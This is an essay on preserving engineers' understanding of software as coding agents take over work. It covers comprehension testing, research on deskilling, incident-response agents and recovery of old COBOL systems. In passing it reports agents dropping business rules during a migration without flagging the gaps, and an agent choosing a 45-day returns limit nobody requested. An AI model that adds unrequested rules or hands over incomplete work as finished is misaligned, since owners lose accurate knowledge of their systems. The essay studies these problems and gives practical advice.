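| Explain a decision | Why do we stop after three retries? | The bank will suspend our account if we exceed its daily limit |
| Repair a fault | In a copy of the system, the service keeps retrying expired cards. Fix it without an agent. | The service rejects expired cards at once and still retries temporary failures |

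Predictions and repairs are the easiest to mark because the team can run the program to check them, which helps when nobody is sure of the right answer. An explanation has to be compared with a decision record, or a confident guess may pass for the real reason. Finding where a change belongs is close to everyday work, but whoever marks the answer has to know about the warehouse too.

Having people repair a fault is the slowest test and the closest to a real outage. They should have the documents and search tools they would have in an emergency, but not an agent if the part of the system is one they need to understand at the level of code.

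For parts of the system that need only design-level understanding, a team could test whether people can judge an agent's diagnosis. For example, the agent might blame the bank for a cancelled order when the warehouse had released the goods too early. Someone who knows how the two systems fit together should notice the mistake.

Wheeler warns that people can pass such tests without real understanding, as students sometimes do in exams. Using new inputs each time makes memorized answers less useful.

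Tavantzis and colleagues report that one practitioner proposed a quarterly audit. The team would pick files that change often, check which ones AI wrote, and test whether two engineers can explain each. This fits the earlier rule that at least two people should understand each important part.

The team can also use the test results in the truck factor procedure, counting someone as an expert only on the parts where they passed. Testing three people on ten parts takes 30 short tests. Doing this for every file in a large system would be too much work, but it's manageable for payments and login.

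### How much a small test can show

Suppose a team answers 14 of 20 questions correctly, or 70%. A standard 95% range for the true share is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.7), n is the number of questions (20) and z is 1.96. The result is a range from about 48% to 85%, so the team might know less than half of what the questions cover, or most of it. If the team gets 17 right the next quarter, up from 14, the improvement could easily be luck.

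With 56 correct answers out of 80, the range narrows to between 59% and 79%. This range still assumes the questions are a random sample of what people need to know, and that one answer doesn't affect the next. If Ben has misunderstood retries, he may get four questions wrong for the same reason, so the true range is wider.

The individual answers are often more useful than the total. If neither of the two people responsible for payments knows about the bank's limit, the team can see it has a problem without asking 80 questions.

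### Warning signs and their other causes

Teams can also watch for signs in daily work. Storey lists several, including reluctance to change code, unexpected results, slow onboarding and losing track of who knows what. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues add slower recovery from incidents, more failed changes and the habit of pasting errors into a chat without first guessing the cause. All of these can happen for other reasons:

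| Sign | Other possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid changing a part | It has few tests, or a recent outage made them cautious | Ask what a small change would break |
| A change has unexpected effects | A supplier changed its system | See whether the old version now behaves the same way |
| Newcomers take months to become useful | They wait weeks for access, or the business itself is complicated | Ask them what held them up |
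| Incidents take longer to fix | Agents now fix the easy ones, so only hard ones reach people | Compare similar incidents |
| More changes fail | The team is attempting riskier work | Compare changes of a similar size and kind |
| Nobody knows whom to ask | A reorganization moved people around | Ask three people who knows about refunds |
| People paste in errors without guessing the cause | The agent solves routine errors faster | Ask for a guess first, now and then |

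A team that shows none of these signs may still not understand its system, because a capable agent can hide the gap. Storey also cites research in which people who accepted AI's answers with little scrutiny became more confident, even when the AI was wrong. Asking a team whether it understands its system therefore can't replace testing it.

### Keeping the test from becoming a staff ranking

Tavantzis and colleagues advise measuring comprehension only for the team as a whole, because people who think their answers will affect their pay have good reason to hide what they don't know.

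Keeping individual test results private is hard in a team of five, where a manager can often guess who missed a question. It helps to report results by part of the system, for example "only one person could explain refunds". A colleague from another team can run the test and discard the individual answers afterward. The team still needs to know whom to call about refunds, so it can keep a list of people who have shown they know each part, without scores or a record of who failed. Anyone could ask for a walkthrough and try again.

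Individual scores would be a poor way to rank people. If five people share 20 questions, each answers four, and someone who gets two right could have a true score anywhere from 15% to 85%. The questions also differ in difficulty. Ana might do badly on payments while Chen does well on the sales report, only because payments is the harder system.

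## Keeping engineers able to work without the agent

Suppose Ben and Chen pass every test on the payment service this quarter. If an agent makes all the repairs from then on, they may not pass two years later.

Legacy competence, the human ability to run, repair and change an existing system without the agent, takes both knowledge of that system and general skills. Ben knows the payment service, including the bank's limit and the warehouse's four-hour hold. He can also read unfamiliar code, trace a fault to its cause and judge a design, which are skills he could take to another job. He could explain the payment service to an experienced colleague in a few weeks, but he couldn't teach a beginner to debug in that time.

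People who lack a skill may have lost it or may never have learned it. A newsletter from SigNoz, a monitoring-software company, calls these "deskilling" and "never-skilling". Someone who has lost a skill may only need to practise, but someone who never learned it needs training. Most of the evidence on programmers is about never-skilling.

### An experiment on learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio, but over half had been coding for at least seven years. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. After up to 35 minutes of coding, everyone took a quiz without AI.

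The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The published figures imply averages of roughly 51% with AI and 66% without. The AI users were not clearly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median participant working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those using AI, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing their own errors. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

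How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
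| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. The two who scored 86% may have been more curious, and the four who scored lowest may have been struggling from the start. In *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), students who reported using AI for explanations and debugging did not get better results.

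A school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao describes in a study discussed below, provides better evidence. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without the loss in the exam. The kind of help can therefore affect what people learn, at least in school mathematics.

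The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that companies pay engineers to ship software. Faster work also gives engineers more tasks to learn from. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks.

This works only if what engineers learn from each task builds up into the ability to work without the agent. After twenty delegated tasks, an engineer may know where many files are but not how to trace a fault. Goedecke also suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand and suggests that engineers may need to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases.

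The quiz came straight after the coding, so the experiment shows that people failed to pick up a new skill, not that they lost an old one. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to hinder learning more than their chat assistant did, because people have even less to do.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she gave users a higher score if they solved more practice problems on the first try, needed fewer attempts and made fewer quick retries, as someone submitting AI-written answers might.

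Among 5,283 users not known to have reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI, a higher score went with slower improvement. Users who scored one standard deviation higher had a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Among 1,407 users who had reached those finals, there was no clear link. In one of the contests, among people who had started competing since mid-2021, a bigger shift toward the AI-like pattern went with slightly better results, with their teams solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

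Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and only the second group gets through qualifying rounds held without AI. But the AI-like pattern may not come from AI, since it did not rise sharply when ChatGPT came out. On the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to be right first time, newer users were no more likely than older ones to succeed on the first attempt. Codeforces also can't stop people using AI in its own rated contests.

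The study is therefore weak evidence that AI slowed anyone's learning. Yao's practical advice doesn't depend on that result. A record of finished work looks the same whether or not the person learned from it, so finding out requires testing that person without AI.

### Junior developers and their mentors

Mentors of open-source newcomers already have this problem. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects. One had chosen an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

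Time that mentors used to spend teaching now goes to checking, and one organization has left the program because of the work involved. Rules against AI-written code were hard to enforce because mentors could rarely prove who wrote it. Rules requiring contributors to understand their code worked better, since a mentor can ask for an explanation and teach in the same conversation. The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, so these findings reflect only the mentors' views.

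In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Whether they used AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

That rule is sensible, but beginners know how to do very little. If they use AI for the rest, they may never learn enough to judge its work, which Bastos and Ribeiro call the formative paradox. Participants' own remedies included asking for explanations and practising without AI. Nobody tested how well these worked, and participants tended to deny that they depended on AI themselves.

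### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants that ran automatically while a person watched:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they can't, including emergencies.
2. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.
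3. Skills fade without use, and the automation has taken away the routine work that kept them fresh.
4. Later operators never do that routine work. In 1983, many plants still relied on people who had once run them by hand.

An agent can sharply reduce the number of incidents each engineer handles. Suppose four engineers split 40 software incidents a year evenly, so each handles ten. If an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer handles one a year, and it is one the agent couldn't resolve.

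Bainbridge also doubted that watching a machine keeps people alert. Managers can make an operator write down the readings, but the operator can do that without noticing what the numbers are. An engineer who approves an agent's repairs all day could similarly approve them without noticing what they change.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or practising in a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

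Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply directly to programmers, who need to remember how a system behaves and work out what has gone wrong. Other parts of the argument apply less well. A software team can often undo the latest change and investigate later, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes to act. Programmers also have no equivalent of the fine manual control that operators lose.

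### What aviation and medicine show about lost skill

Bainbridge uses aircraft as one example because nobody can switch one off in the air while they think. The example helps explain why pilots need practice, but Bainbridge doesn't measure how much skill they lose or how fast. Training is easier to share in aviation because many pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A company's own software is usually unique, so the team has to build its own practice system from a copy of that software.

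Yao cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the doctors had AI assistance, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. After they got it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a drop of about a fifth.

These doctors already had the skill, so this study comes closer to testing for deskilling than any of the programming studies. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quick visual task, unlike tracing a fault through several programs. The study makes deskilling among programmers more plausible, but we can't use its 6-point drop to estimate how large the effect would be.

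Using AI can also teach people something that lasts. Yao cites a call center where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

### Engineers' worries and their reluctance to work without AI

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 interviews in August 2025. The engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mainly boring or easily checked tasks, according to Briefly's summary of press coverage, *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*. Some worried about the "atrophy of deeper skillsets". One said that with output so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

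Engineers' worries about losing skill do not measure how much skill they have actually lost. The figure for delegation dates from before Anthropic's agents came to write most of the company's merged code.

When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers, some were reluctant to work without it. The study paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour and randomly decided which of their tasks they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Another said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

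Among the ten developers who had also taken part in METR's early-2025 study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. In the earlier study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. The earlier study also paid more, at $150 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance.

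This evidence suggests that the developers won't practise without AI unless somebody sets aside the time, but it doesn't show that they couldn't work without it. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage data measure what people produce with AI, not what they could do alone, so nobody yet knows whether AI is reducing skill across the profession.

### Agents that handle incidents

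On-call engineers, who respond when a system fails, may have the most to lose from a lack of practice. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents the company is developing to handle complex on-call work. The case for these agents is strong because they can search logs far faster than a person, spare engineers from getting up at 3 a.m., and give them more time to prevent the next failure.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, describes asking Claude to look into some server errors one New Year's Eve. Claude traced them to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created the same way and concluded it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug.

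Claude was much worse at telling causes from effects. In one recurring failure, the system lost a store of saved calculations and had to redo them, so the number of requests doubled just as the errors appeared. Claude kept attributing the errors to a rise in demand and recommending more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He knew the explanation was wrong because he had seen the failure before, but he expects a new colleague would believe Claude.

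He isn't sure how that colleague will get the same experience if Claude handles the easy incidents. The incident-management consultancy Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers first become less familiar with the system they used to troubleshoot every week, and later get worse at debugging in general. This order makes sense, but Great Circle bases it on reasoning rather than measurement.

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports research in which people did much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and much worse with a wrong one. The summary of a talk by Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, says that relying too much on AI can double recovery times, but gives no data. The best policy probably depends on how often the agent is wrong, which a team can check against its own past incidents.

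### A practice plan

The plan below is for a team of five who look after payments and other critical parts. The costs assume $100 an hour, as before. No study has tested whether these exercises preserve programmers' skills.

| Practice | Yearly cost | Sign that it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly repair drill | 72 hours, $7,200 | People find the causes of new faults and reject wrong diagnoses | Bainbridge's argument and the debugging gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment |
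| Four rotations a year through critical parts | 160 hours, $16,000 | At least two people can repair each part unaided | Mostly individual experience |
| One day a week without the agent for a learner | 184 hours, $18,400 | The learner can debug and explain unfamiliar code alone | Short randomized experiments |
| Two rehearsals a year of losing the model | 40 hours, $4,000 | Fewer tasks come to a halt each time | Real outages show the need, but nobody has tested rehearsals |

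The repair drill follows the same rules as the planted-fault test described earlier. One person spends two hours preparing the fault, and two others spend two hours finding and fixing it. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the drills should vary and teach general methods, such as comparing a failed request with a successful one. Some drills should start with a wrong diagnosis from an agent, like the one that blamed rising demand, to see whether people check the diagnosis before acting.

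In a rotation, an engineer spends two weeks on an unfamiliar part of the software and makes some small changes by hand. The estimate assumes the engineer works at half speed. Palcuie says handling Claude's incidents alone for his first three months was a fast but stressful way to learn the system, so it would be better to pair the newcomer with an expert.

Too much rotation would spread knowledge thinly. Yao cites research in which experience with one particular system raised programmers' productivity the most, while variety helped only up to a point. Having a few people take turns on a few critical parts is therefore safer than rotating everyone.

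On their day without the agent, learners should do small but real tasks. They should try each task themselves before asking a colleague or a chat assistant for a hint. The cost estimate assumes that on these days, 46 weeks a year, they work half as fast as they would with an agent.

Telling people not to use AI isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people told to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stronger warning. They were paid online participants, but a junior engineer with a deadline has a reason to do the same. The junior could also end the day by repairing a small fault beside a colleague.

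To practice working without the model, the team blocks access to every AI provider for half a day. Someone then makes a small change, rolls back a release, restores a backup and responds to a simulated alert. The first attempt may reveal that another tool, such as the one that summarizes alerts, also depends on the model. Losing the model is a real possibility for Palcuie, who has to repair Claude without its help when it goes down. A separate exercise can test the switch to a second provider.

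The whole plan takes 456 hours, about 5% of the team's working year, and costs $45,600. Adding the $36,000 assumed earlier for keeping people informed about payments brings the total to less than half of the $200,000 a year that payments could lose. Practice would have to prevent a good part of that loss to be worth it, and nobody has shown how much it prevents. A team that can afford only one exercise could start by rehearsing the loss of the model, because that exercise is the cheapest and shows which skills people are already missing.

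### Which skills can lapse

An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) asks whether losing basic skills matters if people get more done with better results. Often it doesn't. Programmers once routinely wrote assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions almost one by one. Compilers took over that work, and most programmers today manage well without that skill.

Assembly was safe for most people to forget because compilers are dependable and keep working when the network is down. Enough specialists also still know it to build the compilers. Before letting another skill go, a team can ask:

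- Would people need it if the agent failed or were unavailable?
- Can they check the agent's work without it?
- Could they relearn it, or hire someone who has it, before the delay did serious harm?

Engineers don't need to remember the exact command for formatting a date, since anyone can look it up and see whether the result is right. Shen and Tamkin also expect this kind of detail to matter less. Engineers do need to keep the ability to trace a fault, because they need it most when the agent has failed and can't learn it during an outage.

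A team needs only a few people to keep some skills. For example, whoever is on call must be able to write a database query when the model is down, but the rest of the team can let that skill lapse and rely on the agent, which can write queries faster than most engineers.

Letting engineers stop debugging by hand is riskier with beginners. A senior engineer can probably relearn it with practice, but a junior who never learned has no earlier skill to recover. Hiring is a safe fallback only while other companies keep training people, and it is already hard to find anyone who knows some old programming languages.

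## Recovering an old system that nobody understands

Banks and governments began losing the experts on their oldest systems long before coding agents existed. Much of this software is in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and many of the people who wrote it have retired. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 220 billion lines of COBOL are still running.

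The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. For its latest review of old systems, *Information Technology* (2025), it asked 24 agencies which of their systems most needed modernizing, then picked the 11 most urgent from the 69 they named. Those 11 are 23 to 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that the agencies can't remove without modernizing. Only three of the 11 had a complete modernization plan.

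Replacing such systems often goes badly. According to GAO, the Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts over planning, cost and slow delivery. The fourth, a commercial product, reached five medical centers before complaints from veterans and clinicians led the department to pause the rollout in April 2023, though it has since resumed. Even a completed migration can be very expensive. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou et al., 2025) cites one at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that took five years and cost $749.9 million.

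An organization that doesn't know what its old system does can't check whether a new one does the same, though GAO doesn't blame the failures on lost knowledge in particular.

### Six steps for recovering a system

1. Find out what runs and who depends on it.
2. Record what it does now with characterization tests.
3. Have an agent extract the rules and trace where data goes.
4. Check the results with surviving experts and users.
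5. Write down the reasons, and the questions nobody could answer.
6. Make one small change to prove that people understand the system.

Each step is established practice or has some evidence behind it, but no published study appears to have followed a team through all six.

The first step, listing what exists, is harder than it sounds. GAO says the extent of old technology in the federal government is unknown, and CGI (2026), a consulting company, describes a bill that would make agencies list every old system they use. For a single system, the team needs a list of its programs, scheduled jobs, shared files and reports. Logs should cover at least 13 months, or the team may mistake a program that runs only at year-end for one that is no longer used. The list also matters for step 3. HKU SPACE's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a repost of a vendor's article, warns that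 an AI given one program can't see the shared data definitions and other programs that the program relies on.

### Testing a missing cent

A characterization test records what an existing program does now, whether or not that is what it should do. Suppose a bank pays 1% interest a year, and its program contains these lines:

```cobol
01 BALANCE   PIC 9(7)V99.
01 INTEREST  PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.01
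```

The second line gives `INTEREST` five digits before the decimal point and two after it. On a balance of $1,045.90, the interest is 10.459, which has one decimal place too many. COBOL normally cuts off the extra digits, as Fujitsu's *ROUNDED Phrase* explains, so the program stores 10.45. To round instead, the programmer has to write `COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED`. The last digit then goes up by one if the first digit cut off is five or more, according to Micro Focus' *The ROUNDED Phrase*. Here that digit is 9, so the program would store 10.46.

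Now suppose an agent translates the program into Python and rounds the interest to two decimals. This looks sensible, and the customer gets $10.46.

Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, gives a simple way to catch such a difference. You write a test with an expected value that is certainly wrong and run it on the old program. The failure message shows the real value, which you paste into the test:

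```python
def test_drops_fractions_of_a_cent():
    # Recorded from the old program. Reason unknown.
    assert calculate("1045.90") == "10.45"
```

Here `calculate` passes the balance to whichever program the team is testing. The old program passes, and the translation fails with 10.46.

The test needs a balance for which the two programs give different results. At $1,045.10, the interest is $10.451, and both programs give $10.45. About half of all balances behave like this, so a test of ten random balances would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 times. A rule for accounts opened on February 29 would be much easier to miss, so the team should replay a full year of real transactions, with personal details removed. It should also record the results on the machine and compiler that the bank uses, because the same COBOL can round differently on others, according to the vendor's article.

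The extra cents would cost a bank with a million accounts only about $5,000 a year, but the test can't show which program is right. Only a record or someone who knows the answer can settle that. If the account terms say the bank ignores fractions of a cent, the translation is wrong. If the law requires rounding, the old program may have underpaid customers for decades. Another program might also add up the interest independently, and then the books would no longer balance.

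Users may rely on behavior that looks like a mistake. Feathers once fixed a bug and got complaints from people who had considered it a feature. More than a few cents at a bank can also be at stake. GAO's earlier *Information Technology* report, from 2016, says that the Social Security Administration determined retirement benefits with 162 subsystems written in COBOL.

### From extracted rules to a first change

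An agent that read only the `COMPUTE` line would probably report that interest is 1% of the balance. It would miss that fractions are dropped, because this results from the declaration of `INTEREST`, which may be hundreds of lines away. *CoSTAR* (2026) describes a tool designed to include such limits in its summaries of COBOL code.

*AgentModernize* (2026) has its agent give each rule a plain description, a location in the code and a level of confidence, and mark whether the code states the rule or only implies it. For the bank, a list like that could also say whom to ask:

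| Rule | Location | Reason | Who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest is 1% of the balance | Line 2,140 | Account terms | Savings department |
| The program drops fractions of a cent | Line 85 | Unknown | Legal department, retired programmer |
| Accounts starting with 9 earn no interest | Line 2,133 | Unknown | Branch staff |

People often recognize an example more easily than a rule, so the team should bring real bank statements to these conversations. Branch staff might remember that numbers starting with 9 came from a bank taken over in 1994. If neither the lawyers nor the retired programmer can explain the dropped fractions, the team should keep the behavior and write down that the reason is unknown, along with whom it asked and when.

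Naur doubted that anyone could revive a program's theory from documents alone, so the procedure ends with the team changing the system instead of writing a report. For example, the bank might stop paying interest on balances under $100. Before making the change, the team predicts which of its 200 recorded tests will give a different result. If it expects three results to change and eleven do, it has missed something, perhaps a tax report that uses the same figure. One correct prediction doesn't show that the team understands the whole system, but it is better evidence than a list of rules.

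### How well AI explains old code

In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026), experts judged AI summaries of COBOL code from a sample credit card system. The paper describes a test of 100 pieces of code, but its results table covers only 30. The experts accepted 22 of those 30 summaries (73%). Eight summaries left out details such as error handling, unusual cases or checks on the data. Maintainers need these details because they are hard to guess from a program's general purpose.

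The researchers, some of whom work for the IT services company Infosys, also scored how far each summary could be trusted. They suggest using the high-scoring summaries without review, so people would check only the other 43%. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-scoring summaries. At these rates, a system with 1,000 such pieces would have about 33 faulty summaries that nobody checked. This may be acceptable for code that produces a sales report, but not for code that calculates interest.

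Lei and colleagues report that AI explanations conveyed the purpose of nine of the 11 COBOL projects they tested (82%), as judged by another language model. The standard was fairly low, since the judge compared each explanation with the project's short introductory file. Someone could know a program's general purpose without knowing, for example, that it drops fractions of a cent.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* (Kalohia, 2026) reports the largest time saving. A system that combines conventional code analysis with a language model made the analysis of 3.4 million lines of old code about 3.2 to 3.3 times faster. Kalohia writes for EPAM, a company that sells software services, and the code is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. AI could plausibly speed up the first reading this much, but checking the rules with people may take longer than the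 reading, and faster analysis doesn't shorten those conversations.

*Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (June 2025) comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, rather than from a vendor. It found that language models showed promise but still needed people to step in and oversee them. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### How well AI translates old code

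The most informative study of translation, *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), used Claude Code to move 12 features of a real shopping-mall management program from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft no longer supports, to C#. Alves, who maintains the old program, first listed 331 business rules and database operations in those features by hand. After the agent had finished, he checked how many the new code preserved.

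| Complexity of the feature | Features | Rules and operations preserved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |

Overall, the agent preserved 70%. Of the 100 items it failed to preserve, it left out 94, including whole imports, reports and notifications next to the main feature, and implemented the other six wrongly or incompletely. In one case, the old program emailed the managers who had to approve a purchase and held the request until they answered. The new program saved the request but did not notify them.

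Missing code is hard to find by reading the new program, because every line there can look correct. Alves could find it because he had the list. The migration cost $50 and took the agent an hour, but those figures leave out the work of making the list and checking the result, which probably cost far more.

The agent also had only one attempt at each feature, with no feedback from a person. A team that showed it the missing rules would surely get better results, and stronger models have come out since the experiment in April 2026. Still, the agent had access to all the old code for each feature, so missing files don't explain most of these omissions. It did worst on rules scattered across the screens' code or implied by a setting.

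Entin and colleagues had four older, fairly small models translate 319 short COBOL programs into C. The first translations passed between 29% and 39% of the tests. The researchers then generated extra tests from the old programs and had the models repair what failed. The pass rate rose to between 58% and 72%, although no translation passed every test. Many of the tests used strange inputs, such as invisible characters, that may never occur in practice. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the improvement is a good reason to record the old system's behavior in tests before translating it.

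A conventional translation tool, which works by fixed rules, would preserve the behavior much more reliably, but its output can be almost unreadable. In one example from Entin and colleagues, such a tool produced 283 lines of C for a task that a person could write in about 20. A company that translated its whole system this way would still have code that people struggle to read.

IBM's *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) notes that no general method can prove that any two programs always behave alike. Most teams therefore have to rely on tests. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) reports that COBOL also lacks strong public benchmarks, and proposes having agents generate realistic programs to fill the gap. Results will probably be worse on bank code that people have patched for 40 years than on short sample programs.

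### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Games are a much easier case. In what hobbyists call matching decompilation, they start with only a finished game's machine code and write source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that this used to be "brutally difficult" and that AI now does it easily.

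The work suits agents because they can check every attempt against the original game. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the result byte by byte, and try again without asking anybody. A bank moving from COBOL to Java can't check its work this way, because the two versions will never match byte for byte. It has to compare their behavior on inputs somebody chose.

A perfect match also doesn't make the code understandable. Compilers normally discard variable names, so the code would match even if every variable name were meaningless. Someone still has to work out that a certain number is the height of a jump.

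Volunteers who decompile games used to learn the work as they went along. The site decomp.dev, which started in 2024, tracked their projects with progress bars that helped motivate them, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* (2026). In October 2026, its operator, Luke Street, announced that the public index would close. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that Street blamed a wave of low-effort AI output for breaking the community side of the work. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also mentions "bad actors" who abuse the volunteers' open projects.

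Koebler's headline attributes the closure to AI making the work too easy, but Street complains more about how people use AI. Either way, people may now recover readable source code for games faster, while fewer people learn how the games work. The same could happen at a company if an agent recovered its old system in a weekend and no employee took part.

### Repairing, translating, rewriting or keeping the system

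| Option | In its favor | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | It works, and nobody has to convert anything | Security holes stay open and experts keep leaving |
| Repair it in the same language | The team can go in small steps and compare each with the old behavior | It still needs people who know the language |
| Translate it | More programmers can read the new language | The new version may leave out rules that nobody listed |
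| Rewrite or replace it | The organization can drop rules it no longer needs | It costs the most, and users may lose behavior they rely on |

The argument for keeping an old system comes partly from companies that profit from it. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026) writes that translating code is quite different from modernizing a platform. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL. The point is still sound, because a bank's programs also depend on how the mainframe stores data and schedules jobs. Keeping the system makes sense if it rarely changes and the organization can isolate it from outside networks, as one agency told GAO it had done. It makes less sense if the system has security holes that nobody can fix.

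Repairing an old system in its existing language deserves more attention than it usually gets. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes agents updating part of GAMESS, a chemistry program, from 1970s Fortran to modern Fortran. The new code had to give exactly the same numerical results and fit into a program of about a million lines without changes to the other parts. Staying in the same language avoids most of the problems of moving between languages, such as different rounding. A bank could update its COBOL the same way, and agents make this more practical by helping people read a language they barely know.

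Translation is the better choice when the language or the machine is the problem, for example if the bank can't hire anyone to check the agent's COBOL. Rewriting is better when the business has changed so much that half the old rules are obsolete, but it is the riskiest choice for a team that doesn't yet know which rules those are.

All four options go better after the recovery procedure, since even a team that keeps the system needs to know what to do when it stops. A sensible default is to recover the rules first, then repair the worst problems in place, and replace one part at a time if that isn't enough.

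### Recent systems that agents wrote

The same steps should help with an agent-written system that nobody has studied, though no one seems to have tested this. Much of the work is easier because the code is in a modern language, it probably has some tests, and whoever asked for it may still work there. Any saved sessions also show what the team asked for.

Recovering the reasons for a program's rules is difficult when some of those reasons never existed. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent only for a returns page, and the agent writes a program that refuses returns after 45 days, a limit it chose itself. If a bank's program has followed an odd rule for 40 years, somebody has probably had cause to complain about it or come to rely on it, but the shop's limit is two months old and has no such history.

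Step 4 therefore changes. Asking why the limit is 45 days would only encourage somebody to make up a reason. The team should instead ask how many days the manager wants, and check whether the website has already promised customers 45. The team can then record that an agent chose the limit and the manager confirmed it in December 2026, so the next maintainer has an actual decision to work from.

An agent could write thousands of characterization tests in an afternoon, and later agents would then try to preserve every accidental behavior those tests captured. It helps to label each test "recorded" if it only captures what the system does, or "decided" if someone chose that behavior, and to let people change a recorded test once they have checked who depends on the behavior.

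Agent-written systems also change faster than old ones, so a list of rules that took three weeks to check could be out of date by the time the team finishes. The team can stop agents from changing the part it is studying, or recover one small part at a time, starting with payments. For a small program that few people use, it may be less work to start again and have people decide the rules before an agent writes any code.
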